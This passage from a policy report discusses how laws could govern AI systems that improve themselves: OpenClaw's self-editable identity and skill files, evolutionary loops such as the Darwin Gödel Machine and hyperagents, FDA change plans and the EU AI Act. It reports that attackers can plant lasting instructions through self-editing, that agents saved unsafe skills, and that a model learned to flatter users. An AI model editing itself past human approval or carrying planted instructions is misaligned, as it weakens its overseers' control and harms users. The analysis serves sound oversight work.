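Hyperagents still can't edit the model, the test tasks, the scoring program or the number of rounds. In the main experiments they also can't change how parents are chosen, though preliminary experiments have let them do so. The researchers kept these parts fixed partly for safety and to stop agents from gaming the evaluation, but they would like future systems to edit more of them.

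### OpenClaw and other personal agents

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers or on rented servers. It can read and send messages, use files and run commands. Much of its behaviour depends on text files that its developers encourage it to edit.

OpenClaw's *Default AGENTS.md*, a set of standard instructions, says that one of these files, SOUL.md, defines the agent's identity, tone and boundaries. It tells the agent to keep the file current. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* adds, "This file is yours to evolve." The template asks the agent to tell the user if it changes the file, but the agent doesn't have to ask first. This request is part of SOUL.md, so the agent may rewrite it too. The software loads the file in normal sessions, so an edit has "real weight", according to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*.

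OpenClaw has loosened its default controls on agents that edit their own skills. Its *Skill Workshop* blog post describes a design where the agent drafts a new skill and the user reviews it before it takes effect. The post gives a good reason for this review: someone can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can affect all later work. By October 2026, according to ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, an unofficial guide, the default was for a background review after a substantial piece of work, which could create or edit the agent's own skills without asking the user or saving an earlier version to restore. A user who wanted to approve every change had to alter two settings.

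A test version published on 15 October removes the approval process. Changes take effect immediately, but the software keeps the previous version so that the user can undo them. Undoing a change can help with a clumsy email routine, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent. For people who had chosen to review proposals, the recommended upgrade command turns learning off, which is the cautious choice.

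Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that install the tools they need, fix bugs they encounter and document what they learn. Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, also saves its own skills. Nous Research's *Skills System* explains that Hermes's approval check applies only if the user has switched it on.

It is hard to tell how many people use OpenClaw. Firecrawl, which sells web-scraping tools and publishes its own skill, counted more than 13,700 skills on ClawHub, the public registry. One of the three most downloaded was called "self-improving-agent", which suggests a good deal of interest in self-improvement. But the number of users can't be worked out from skill and download counts.

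OpenClaw's security record is poor. Firecrawl reports that an audit in February 2026 flagged 341 skills on ClawHub as malicious. The first confirmed theft of an OpenClaw configuration by malware also occurred that month, and the developers fixed a flaw that had let attackers take over the connection to a running agent. None of these incidents required an agent to modify itself. But self-editing can make an attack last longer, because an attacker who briefly controls the agent can have it write a harmful instruction into SOUL.md or a skill, where it will affect later sessions.

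OpenClaw guards outside skills more closely than the agent's own. If an outside skill triggers a warning, OpenClaw requires explicit approval before installing it, which an automatic installation can't give. ClawDocs describes a security scan that runs when someone applies a skill proposed by the agent, but direct edits create no proposal, so they may escape the scan. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, every combination of agent and method saved unsafe skills, which suggests that the agent's own skills should be treated with just as much suspicion.

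### Should a ban cover scaffolds?

A serious ban on self-improvement has to cover scaffolds, because a rule that covered only weights would miss the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the clearest published examples of a system improving itself. But a ban on every scaffold edit would treat an agent that adopts a friendlier tone in its SOUL.md file the same as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran 80 rounds of evolutionary search.

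A better rule would target loops that generate variants of an agent, score them and build on the results. It would be strictest with loops that can also edit their own improvement procedure. The agent should not be able to edit the scoring program, its own permissions or the means of stopping it. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper similarly suggests an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. OpenClaw, by contrast, keeps its boundaries in an editable text file, so its real limits have to come from permissions that the agent can't change.

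### Who would be the offender?

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the easier case, because a known team deliberately started the loop and published the results. The team could argue that it had approved the whole process, but that is standing approval at best, and the Beijing red line requires "explicit" approval. Calling each variant a new system wouldn't help, since the red line also covers new systems. The red line is addressed to AI systems, so a law based on it would have to specify who the offender is, presumably the researchers or their institutions.

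ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would more clearly forbid the project. AI models diagnosed the faults and wrote the changes, which is a "major role" on any reading. The variants also came from a search for high scores, so they are more like "found systems" than the coding assistant's notes are. The LessWrong moratorium would also cover the project, because the software uses an agent's results to make the next change without a person judging it.

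Under the British draft, the defence would be that people had approved the methods in advance. The researchers did approve the search, but the models chose each new agent's design, so 80 rounds of unapproved designs would probably count as automated AI research. The people who launched the run would be the main defendants, along with the institutions behind them. They could still be exempt, because the draft does not cover work done wholly outside the United Kingdom. One of the lead researchers on hyperagents is at the University of Edinburgh but did the work during an internship at Meta, so a court would first have to establish where it was done.

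No company oversees the changes OpenClaw makes to itself. The user is the operator, but may have no technical knowledge and may not know that the background review exists. Telling the user about a change afterwards doesn't count as approval under the Beijing red line. A new tone is hardly an improvement, but a skill that lets the agent finish a task it used to fail arguably is. If the red line forbids the ability to self-improve without approval, and not just the act, every installation with the default settings violates it. The red line gives no basis for deciding whether the violator is the user who installed the software or the developers who chose the defaults.

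The British draft wouldn't affect most OpenClaw users, since a routine for sorting email isn't AI research. But a user who told the agent to spend the night redesigning and testing itself would be running a small Darwin Gödel Machine, and the draft's maximum penalty for automated AI research is life imprisonment. Zhang and colleagues paid about $5 to test an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks. At that price, testing 80 variants would cost around $400, plus the cost of writing the changes, and the authorities would have little chance of noticing.

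Under the draft, there might be no offender if an agent acquired a dangerous skill by itself. Suppose OpenClaw's background review gradually built a set of skills for breaking into networks. The user didn't intend this, and if she knew little about the software, a prosecutor might struggle to show that she had been reckless. The developers wrote the feature but never ran her agent. The company supplying the model would see the requests, but might not be able to tell a change to the agent from any other edit to a file. If she ran an open model on her own computer, no company would see the requests.

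The American pause would be either too broad or too narrow. If skills and instruction files are part of a covered system, a user "modifies" that system whenever her agent saves a skill, and she could break the law just by keeping the default settings. If they aren't, the pause would not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine either, however much it improves. The draft treaty's ceilings would not apply in either case. Its research restrictions might, but they would apply more easily to the published experiments than to a program already on people's computers.

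For personal agents, it is more practical to regulate the defaults developers choose than each user's conduct. A law could require anyone who distributes such software to ship it with approval turned on for changes to skills and instructions. Users could still remove the check, since the code is open, but they would have to do so deliberately. OpenClaw's October test version no longer offers that check.

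## Why developers want systems that keep learning

Several leading developers are trying to build AI that keeps learning, which a ban on continual learning would forbid. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, counts continual learning among the main things missing from today's AI. Others in the industry think AI can do nearly everything it needs to do without continual learning. If they are right, a ban on retraining deployed models would do little to limit AI's usefulness.

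### The case for learning on the job

By June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) had spent more than a hundred hours trying to make language models tidy his transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays. He rated them "5/10" at these tasks, which impressed him, but they didn't improve with practice. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. He called the lack of continual learning in models "a huge huge problem".

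Users teach a model mainly by rewriting its instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing the next one a page of notes. Models do learn within a session. After Patel rewrote a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model made good suggestions for the next paragraph, but it lost that grasp of his style when the session ended. Summaries didn't reliably preserve such lessons. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

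In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, published that April, the leading reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) made the broader prediction that agents will become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience" instead of from human data. Sutton had argued in a 2019 essay that systems which learn with massive computing power eventually beat those that build in human intuition, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Learning from experience doesn't have to continue after release, since an agent can also gain experience in simulations beforehand.

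A year after his first essay, Patel explained in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* why simulations may not be enough. Reinforcement learning works best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in identical surroundings. Coding tasks are easy to replicate this way. Purchases on Amazon are harder, because the company would detect and block the bots, and nobody can rerun an election to find out which decision won it. For skills like these, a model can get the useful information only by working in the real world.

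He also complains that 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model. That is too strong, since some companies train later models on their users' data. But users don't benefit from that training until the next model is released.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that a developer might release a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little but can learn any job, with a period of trial and error as part of its deployment. Copies of such a system could learn different jobs at once and combine what they had learned, which people can't do. Patel thinks the result could amount to superintelligence without any recursive self-improvement. A ban on AI that does AI research would not cover this route, because each copy might only be learning to keep accounts or edit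 videos.

### What the developers said and shipped in 2026

Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind, said in January that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". He thought that human-level AI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, and that continual learning could be one of them (Kantrowitz, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, 2026). In February he told a summit in India that developers release their systems "frozen", but that the systems should "continually learn online from experience" and perhaps adapt to each user's situation (Asianet Newsable, *Google DeepMind CEO on AI safety, agentic systems at India summit*, 2026).

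Anthropic's leaders sound more confident that someone will solve continual learning, but less sure that it matters. Chief executive Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that it might be "not as difficult as it seems", and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was working on a single model that learns on the job, with "a good chance" of success in the next year or two, though he added that "you get most of the way there without it".

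The 2026 updates to memory in ChatGPT and Claude changed stored text but not model weights. Cursor's live retraining did change weights. According to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, continual learning in August 2026 still consisted entirely of scaffolds and text files, which often worked clumsily. Claude's memory, for example, led it to end answers with irrelevant remarks about the user's other interests. Pathways AI describes the ideal as a remote worker that learns every day, perhaps through weight updates at night.

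At least two new companies are working on the problem. Sutton and Khurram Javed started Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Engram describes its models as "always training". Its co-founder Jessy Lin argues in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that models are already smart enough for many uses, and that their main weakness is understanding new and changing situations. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, so its interviews are evidence that investors are interested, but not that the products work. If Engram's models are literally always training, any law that relies on approving checkpoints would be hard to apply to them, because there would be no finished version to approve.

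### Whether AI can do without it

Amodei's doubts rest largely on how much a model can learn from its context, which can hold a million tokens. He compares that to days or weeks of human reading. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, but a coding agent just reads it. He says Claude Code users seldom complain that it lacks experience at their company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself records much of what a newcomer has to learn.

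Patel roughly guesses that six months of another job might fill 10 to 100 million tokens. The longest contexts held about 1 to 2 million in January 2026, according to Transformer, so they would have to grow 5 to 100 times longer. Amodei calls this an engineering problem. The chips must store the model's working record of the whole context, and developers must train models on texts as long as the ones they will later process. Patel doubts that this record can keep growing as a model learns from more users. He also thinks that compressing experience into weights helps a model apply it to new cases. Hassabis seems to agree that longer contexts aren't enough. In June he said that agents also need memory, a way to consolidate it and protection against forgetting, according to Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026).

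Other sceptics doubt that continual learning deserves so much attention. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that researchers find irresistible, and expects larger systems to give the same result without extra work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's first essay that on most useful tasks, models were limited mainly by being poor agents or getting confused. For the podcast work, he thought fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, but nobody had made it into an easy feature. His reply dates from 2025, though, and a failure to learn may hold agents back more as they get better at everything else.

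Much of this dispute rests on impressions. Amodei's account of his customers' complaints is no stronger as evidence than Patel's account of his transcripts, and people misjudge how much these tools help them. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive.

GitHub Copilot's record is better evidence that ordinary releases are enough, because its suggestions improved without live retraining about as much as Cursor's did with it. SEAL's results on puzzles support the opposite view, since training helped where reading examples had not. A ban on updating weights during use would therefore probably do little harm to a coding assistant today, but it might do much more harm in a job where the lessons are hard to write down.

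If developers would lose little under a ban that allows notes and long contexts, because these serve the same purpose as the banned methods, most of the learning will continue. A ban that also covered notes and scaffolds would stop more of it, but developers would lose more because they could no longer use these substitutes.

### How commercial pressure could weaken a ban

A ban would meet more resistance if it came late. After six months, an assistant's notes on someone's work may be as hard to replace as an experienced editor, and a law that deleted them would make that person start again. It is documented that companies routinely build such memory into their products and often switch it on by default. Users may plausibly come to depend on it enough to fight a law, but that is a prediction.

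Competition would add to the resistance. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" as it tried to keep growing its revenue tenfold each year. Sutskever expects "a strong force to deploy" systems that learn quickly, unless regulation stops it, and he expects countries with friendlier rules to grow faster. The pressure is documented, at least by someone under it, but the claim that complying firms will fall behind their competitors is a forecast.

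Developers barred from building systems that keep learning might fall behind competitors slowly. In December 2025, Patel expected companies to start by releasing partial versions of continual learning, and he didn't expect runaway gains for the first company to achieve it. A national ban would still put local firms at a disadvantage, because a developer in London would face limits that a rival in California might avoid.

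Companies would then probably ask for exemptions, starting with personalisation and security fixes. This prediction is based on the wording of the proposals, not on a record of lobbying. Both requests would be reasonable, since a strict rule could block even the reversal of a bad update. But Hassabis describes personalisation as part of continual learning, so exempting it could exempt much of what the law was meant to restrict. An exemption for security fixes should cover repairs to the assistant's own software, but a company might also claim it for retraining a model to find security holes, which can make the model better at exploiting them.

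Developers could also move the learning to a part of the system that the rule doesn't cover. Documented agents with fixed weights already learn through notes, skills and edits to their scaffolds. Developers built these features for technical and commercial reasons, however, so it is only a prediction that they would use them to avoid a law.

A rule against continuous retraining could have a similar effect on the weights. An *AI 2027* co-author, replying to Patel, described a company moving to fine-tuning its model on data from real jobs every week, and eventually every day. Under such a rule, the company could call each update a new release. To prevent this, legislators would have to set a minimum interval between releases or require tests that take long enough to create one.

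### What supporters of a ban can reply

Commercial value is no evidence of safety, as OpenAI learned from a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Fixed weights also protect users in ways they may not notice. Transformer points out that if every piece of feedback changed a chatbot's weights, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users could make it forget its original training. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart of IBM likes the idea of models that "learn with you" but warns that they could behave differently for different users. People trust today's models partly because they expect them to work consistently from day to day.

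Amodei has made part of the supporters' case. In February 2026 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that learning on the job would create new alignment problems, whereas agents with fixed weights are all, in effect, the same agent. He suggested that doing without continual learning might be one way to make AI safe. He was still sceptical of treaties, but said that a barrier of this kind "doesn't seem dead on arrival". His point about fixed weights is only partly right, because agents with fixed weights can still become less safe through the notes they keep, even harmless ones.

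An opponent could answer that systems become safer through use. Patel cites aircraft and the Linux operating system, which improved because people noticed failures and corrected them. This is a good argument for releasing AI gradually, which Sutskever intends to do. But engineers corrected the aircraft, so the example is a better argument for updates that people design and approve than for systems that change themselves.

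Supporters also have a reason to act soon, because a restriction is easier to pass before people depend on what it forbids. Forecasts differ on how much time that leaves:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 of AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person |
| Co-author of *AI 2027* | 2025 | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | December 2025 | An early version in 2026, and human level after another 5 to 10 years |
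| Douglas | By January 2026 | A satisfying solution in 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | A good chance of a solution in one to two years |

The forecasters are predicting different achievements, so they disagree less than it appears from their dates. Legislators probably still have time to act before many people rely on models that learn every day by updating their weights. People already use models that keep notes, so legislation on those would come late.

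Limits on computing power may also work only until someone solves the problem. In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP over a lifetime. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a person, three lifetimes of learning would fit under the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run. Greenblatt expects AI research to be fully automated before machines learn that efficiently.

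## Changes approved in advance: medical devices and the EU AI Act

Lawmakers who wanted to exempt routine updates from a ban could borrow from two existing laws. American law on medical devices and the European Union's AI Act both let a company describe future changes to a product before its first assessment. The company can then make those changes after release without a new assessment, but any other significant change requires one.

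### From locked devices to change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so a company that makes a significant change usually has to file again. This works well for a "locked" algorithm, which doesn't change in use, but it slows down a company that wants to keep retraining its model on data from new patients.

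In 2019, FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes the changes it intends to make to a device and how it will test them. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a company does not have to file again for a change that is consistent with a plan FDA approved along with the device. The device must remain safe and effective and keep its intended use. FDA may also set performance requirements and require the company to notify people if the device stops working as intended.

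FDA published detailed guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued a new edition in August 2025. Under the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan still has three parts: the modifications, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Although the guidance isn't binding, companies must follow their plans once they are approved. According to the 2024 edition, a device is generally illegal to sell if the company departs from its plan.

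### What a plan contains

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the company expects from it. The earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the company can test. Retraining on more data of the same kind or adding support for a new scanner may qualify.

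The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update to users. It sets pass marks in advance and requires the test data to be kept separate from the people and software doing the training. If a change fails its tests for a reason connected with the plan, the company records the failure and doesn't release the change.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how the changes affect one another, and describes their cumulative effect.

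FDA asks the company to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version. Five updates that each lowered a device's detection rate by three percentage points might look tolerable one at a time, but comparison with the original would show a drop of 15 points. The three short proposals and the British draft give no baseline for judging an improvement.

FDA also expects most changes to a plan to require a new submission. A device can therefore change under its approved procedure, but the procedure itself stays fixed. Hyperagents are intended to remove this kind of limit.

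Both editions of the guidance include invented scenarios, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note of the current one. These are from the 2024 edition:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms after retraining | Predicting a crisis before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software | Running on two more smartphones | Reading images from a thermal camera |
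| Feeding-tube software | Detecting more misplaced tubes on X-rays | Detecting a collapsed lung on the same X-rays |
| Ventilator software | Better settings for patients with a particular disorder | The same improvement, tested against a different standard |

The patient monitor scenario is the most relevant to a ban on self-improvement. The maker retrains the model as planned, hoping to detect more crises, and finds that the scores haven't changed. But the model can now also predict crises. FDA would require a new submission, because the plan had no method for testing predictions. An approved retraining can therefore still lead to a review if it produces a new ability. The weakness is that somebody has to notice the new ability. The maker in the scenario did, and wanted to advertise it, but the tests in the plan would have shown no change.

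### Automatic updates and local versions

The 2024 edition covers both updates that engineers make by hand and updates that software makes without human intervention, which it also calls "continuous learning". The company must specify which kind it proposes and how often the device will change. FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates but warns that they are more complex. It suggests setting boundaries on what these updates may change, but doesn't specify which boundaries would be enough. It also recommends discussing them with the agency first. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review, likewise cautions that a plan under the current edition is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

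A medical device could in principle retrain itself overnight without anyone approving each version, if the FDA had already approved the training loop, its limits and its tests. The strict reading of the Beijing red line would forbid the same device.

A plan may also allow different versions at different hospitals. The company has to explain which local conditions justify the difference, and the labelling should describe changes specific to the user's site. The ventilator software in the FDA's scenario adapts in this way, and its maker checks the new settings against patients' outcomes and harmful events before installing them.

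### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve is a program that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which the maker, IMVARIA, developed under that plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

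The first version used only the scan. The second adds another model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air the patient can breathe out after a full breath. If the breathing measurement is missing, the program uses the first version.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. They had surgical tissue for 94.7% of the patients, so they could be fairly sure of the diagnoses. The first version detected 34 of the 83 cases and the second detected 37. Among the 217 patients without the disease, false positives fell from 29 to 26.

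The plan's test was whether the second version might be substantially worse. It required:

lower confidence limit of (new rate − old rate) > −10 percentage points

This applied to both the share of sick patients the program detected and the share of other patients it correctly cleared. Detection rose by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1) and correct clearances by 1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7). The update passed comfortably, but both intervals include zero, so the second version may be no better than the first. Protecting patients from a large loss of accuracy is the sensible priority for a test of this kind, but passing it doesn't establish an improvement.

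The study also shows why local versions would be hard to check. Twenty-nine patients lacked the breathing measurement, and only eight of them had the disease. The program detected five of the eight, or 62.5%, but the confidence interval ran from 30.6% to 86.3%. A hospital that retrained its own copy and tested it on so few patients could hardly tell whether the update had made the program better or worse.

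Frequent updates raise a different problem, because developers who keep testing on the same data can learn its peculiarities. FDA asks companies how they will prevent this. The 300 patients took no part in training, but they had already been used to test the first version. Reusing them once is a minor concern. A company that retrained every night would test on the same patients 365 times a year unless it kept adding new patients.

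Few companies have used these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. In 72% of those plans, they found all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Dabek and colleagues call the low number a missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has identified. Their count doesn't cover how well devices worked after a planned change. The Fibresolve case is encouraging, but it involved one update that engineers designed, so it is weak evidence about devices that would learn continuously.

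### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and tools for hiring or credit scoring. Before release, the provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This definition is separate from the one-third compute rule for general-purpose models.

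Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be, and calls FDA's plans the most developed model for filling that gap.

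The missing detail could matter a great deal, because a provider might write only that its system "will learn from users' corrections and become more accurate", which on a generous reading covers almost any retraining. FDA would probably reject that statement because nobody could test it. Under the AI Act, an outside assessor reviews higher-risk medical devices, but providers of most other high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own. The company that wrote a vague plan may therefore be the only one to judge it before release.

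Article 15 adds a duty with no direct equivalent in FDA's guidance on change plans. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose a hiring tool rejects graduates of a certain college and then learns only from the careers of people the company hired. It gets no data on how the rejected graduates would have performed, so nothing corrects the bias. The moratorium on closed-loop AI proposed on LessWrong would forbid this tool, whereas Article 15 permits the feedback loop and makes the provider responsible for controlling it. Article 15 seems the better approach to bias, but it doesn't address growth in capability. It also wouldn't normally apply to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which learned to flatter users partly from their feedback.

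Companies have little experience with any of these rules. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The model as a moving target

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that rules designed for a finished product can work for one that learns in use.

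Some laws cover models based on the computing power used to train them, and others require audits before release. Both are based on the assumption that a model will change little after release. A model that keeps learning in use could gain a dangerous ability after its audit, or lose a safeguard its developer installed. Wilf-Townsend imagines a model whose work in a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory slowly makes it better at helping someone build a bioweapon, without anyone intending this. If every user's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models to regulate as users.

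He also argues that learning in use separates control of a model from expertise about it. Today AI companies understand their models best and also decide what the models can do, so it makes sense to hold the companies responsible. In his example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, and a software company then adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent uses the product for some time and unintentionally changes it so that it discriminates illegally. The agent caused the change but was probably the person least able to foresee or detect it. Wilf-Townsend thinks learning in use also weakens laws that regulate a developer's general policies, because important changes would happen after the developer had finished its work.

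He concedes that this is speculative, and that learning in use might amount to little more than better memory or might never arrive in general-purpose models. He may be conceding too much, because in the misevolution experiments agents with fixed weights became less safe just by keeping notes.

Advance plans answer the first argument well when one company makes the updates and sends the same version to everyone. The regulator approves a procedure for changing the product, and testing continues for as long as the product changes. Wilf-Townsend himself expects pressure for similar rules on how developers allow their models to change. A plan can also keep experts in control. For example, the insurance product could collect training data from the agent's work but adopt a retrained version only after the software company had tested it for discrimination.

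Plans are much less helpful when each copy learns separately. The software company would have to test thousands of copies, each with few cases to test it on, and might have to inspect confidential client records to do so. Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring individual copies could raise real privacy concerns. If the model ran on the agent's own computer, the company might be unable to test it at all. The tests in a plan would probably also miss the gain in the pharmaceutical laboratory, just as the patient monitor's tests missed its new ability, because tests measure only what somebody thought to include.

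The AI Act could make the problem of expertise worse. Under Article 25, a business that makes a substantial modification to someone else's high-risk system takes on the duties of a provider. If the insurance software sets prices for health cover, it is high-risk, and an unplanned change that made it discriminate could well be substantial. A regulator would have to decide whether the insurance agent "made" this change merely by using the product. If so, the agent would take on duties they have no ability to perform; otherwise, the software company would have to answer for a change it neither planned nor saw.

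### Could a general assistant have a plan?

Fibresolve's output is easier to check than a general assistant's, because Fibresolve answers only one question and surgical tissue can show whether the answer was right. People ask a general assistant questions of every kind, and often nobody can be certain whether its answer was the best one.

FDA has the same difficulty with medical devices built on generative AI. It did not appear to have authorised any by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for comments and sets no policy. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the risks in the paper include uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use and poor visibility into models from other companies.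 Section 515C relies on the intended use to limit what a plan may change, so the limit is much weaker if the boundaries of that use are unclear.

Relying on another company's model is just as awkward. Suppose a hospital chatbot runs on a general-purpose model whose developer retrains it every month. The chatbot's maker can promise to test each new version, but it can't plan changes that it doesn't choose. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists a master file for such models among the paper's topics. This file would let the models' developers give FDA information directly. Filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device's maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). FDA would learn more about the model, but responsibility would stay with a company that has little control over it. This is the problem Wilf-Townsend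 raised about the insurance agent, applied to a device maker.

The paper also considers testing a device's competence in a way loosely based on how doctors train and qualify. According to ExecutiveGov, benchmark tests would come first, followed by confirmation in clinical use. This is a reasonable way to test a device with many uses, since medical examinations also sample from a wide field. But retraining might cause a model to lose an ability suddenly, which is unlikely to happen to a qualified doctor, so the model would have to be tested again after each update.

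The paper's risk scale would transfer more easily. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the scale as rating software on how strongly it directs its user or acts by itself, and on how much harm a wrong output could do. A coding assistant that suggests a line for a hobby website would rank low on both, while one that installs its own code in a bank's payment system would rank high. A regulator could allow the second far fewer changes without a new review.

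A plan for the coding assistant could permit overnight retraining on the day's suggestions, by a fixed recipe. The protocol would test each checkpoint on programming tasks kept out of training and compare it with the original release and the previous night's version. FDA's pass marks are mostly minimum scores, because the main worry about a medical device is that it will get worse. A law against capability growth would also need maximum scores. For example, the assistant might have to keep repairing at least 60% of the test programs while breaking into no more of the test networks than it could at release.

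These maximum scores would have to set many of the limits that the intended use sets for a device, because "help with programming" rules out very little. Finding a security hole, for example, is an ordinary part of the job. The minimum scores would also be less reliable than Fibresolve's. A programmer may accept a suggestion that is wrong, and the GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's measurements before it was released to everyone.

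The assistant's notes would be even harder to include. FDA wants specific changes that a company can test in advance, but a memory store can hold any sentence. A plan could realistically limit only what the notes can affect, such as payments or the agent's permissions.

Some AI products resemble medical devices more closely than others. Cursor's Tab model had one job and received a clear response to every prediction it showed, so its maker could have written a plan with pass marks, a fixed training method and a rule for withdrawing bad versions. A personal agent such as OpenClaw has no fixed job, and each user's copy changes separately, so a plan could specify little and would have no company to carry it out.

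## Who decides on a change and who approves it

A change plan for a medical device is a form of standing approval, because the FDA accepts a class of future changes before the company makes them. People supervise some changes to AI systems more closely than that, and others hardly at all. Four arrangements cover most cases:

| Arrangement | Who decides what changes | When a person approves |
|---|---|---|
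| Human design | Engineers | Before release |
| Case-by-case approval | The AI system proposes a change | Before each change takes effect |
| Standing approval | An automatic loop, within limits people set | Once, before the loop starts |
| Later discovery | The AI system | Afterwards, if at all |

Engineers designed Fibresolve's second version, GitHub's Copilot releases and OpenAI's GPT-4o update, and people approved each one before its full release. OpenClaw's original Skill Workshop used case-by-case approval for new skills. Much of Anthropic's research now works similarly. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, while a person supervised, corrected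 and approved the output.

Cursor's Tab model changed under standing approval, and so did Composer, unless an engineer approved each checkpoint. SEAL, Voyager and the Darwin Gödel Machine also changed under standing approval, because researchers set up each loop and then let it run. Models with test-time training are in the same category because they follow an update rule that engineers wrote. Hyperagents fit less well because they can rewrite part of the procedure that the researchers approved.

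Users usually discover changes to ChatGPT's and Claude's memories, changes to Claude Code's notes, and changes made by OpenClaw's background review after they happen. A user who gives standing approval by switching on such a feature approves only what she knows it can do.

One product can use several approval arrangements. The coding assistant's overnight retraining may have standing approval while nobody approves its notes, so a regulator would have to classify each kind of change separately. A change with less supervision can also be less dangerous than one with more. Nobody approves ChatGPT's note about a user's diet, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine made its large gains under standing approval.

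### Why approval is an attractive line

A lawmaker could permit the changes that a person approves and forbid the rest. The Beijing red line already does this by requiring "explicit human approval", and the British draft does it through its test of "material autonomy". The rule also avoids much of the trouble with the word "improve". A court can establish from emails and logs whether an engineer approved a checkpoint, without deciding whether the checkpoint was an improvement.

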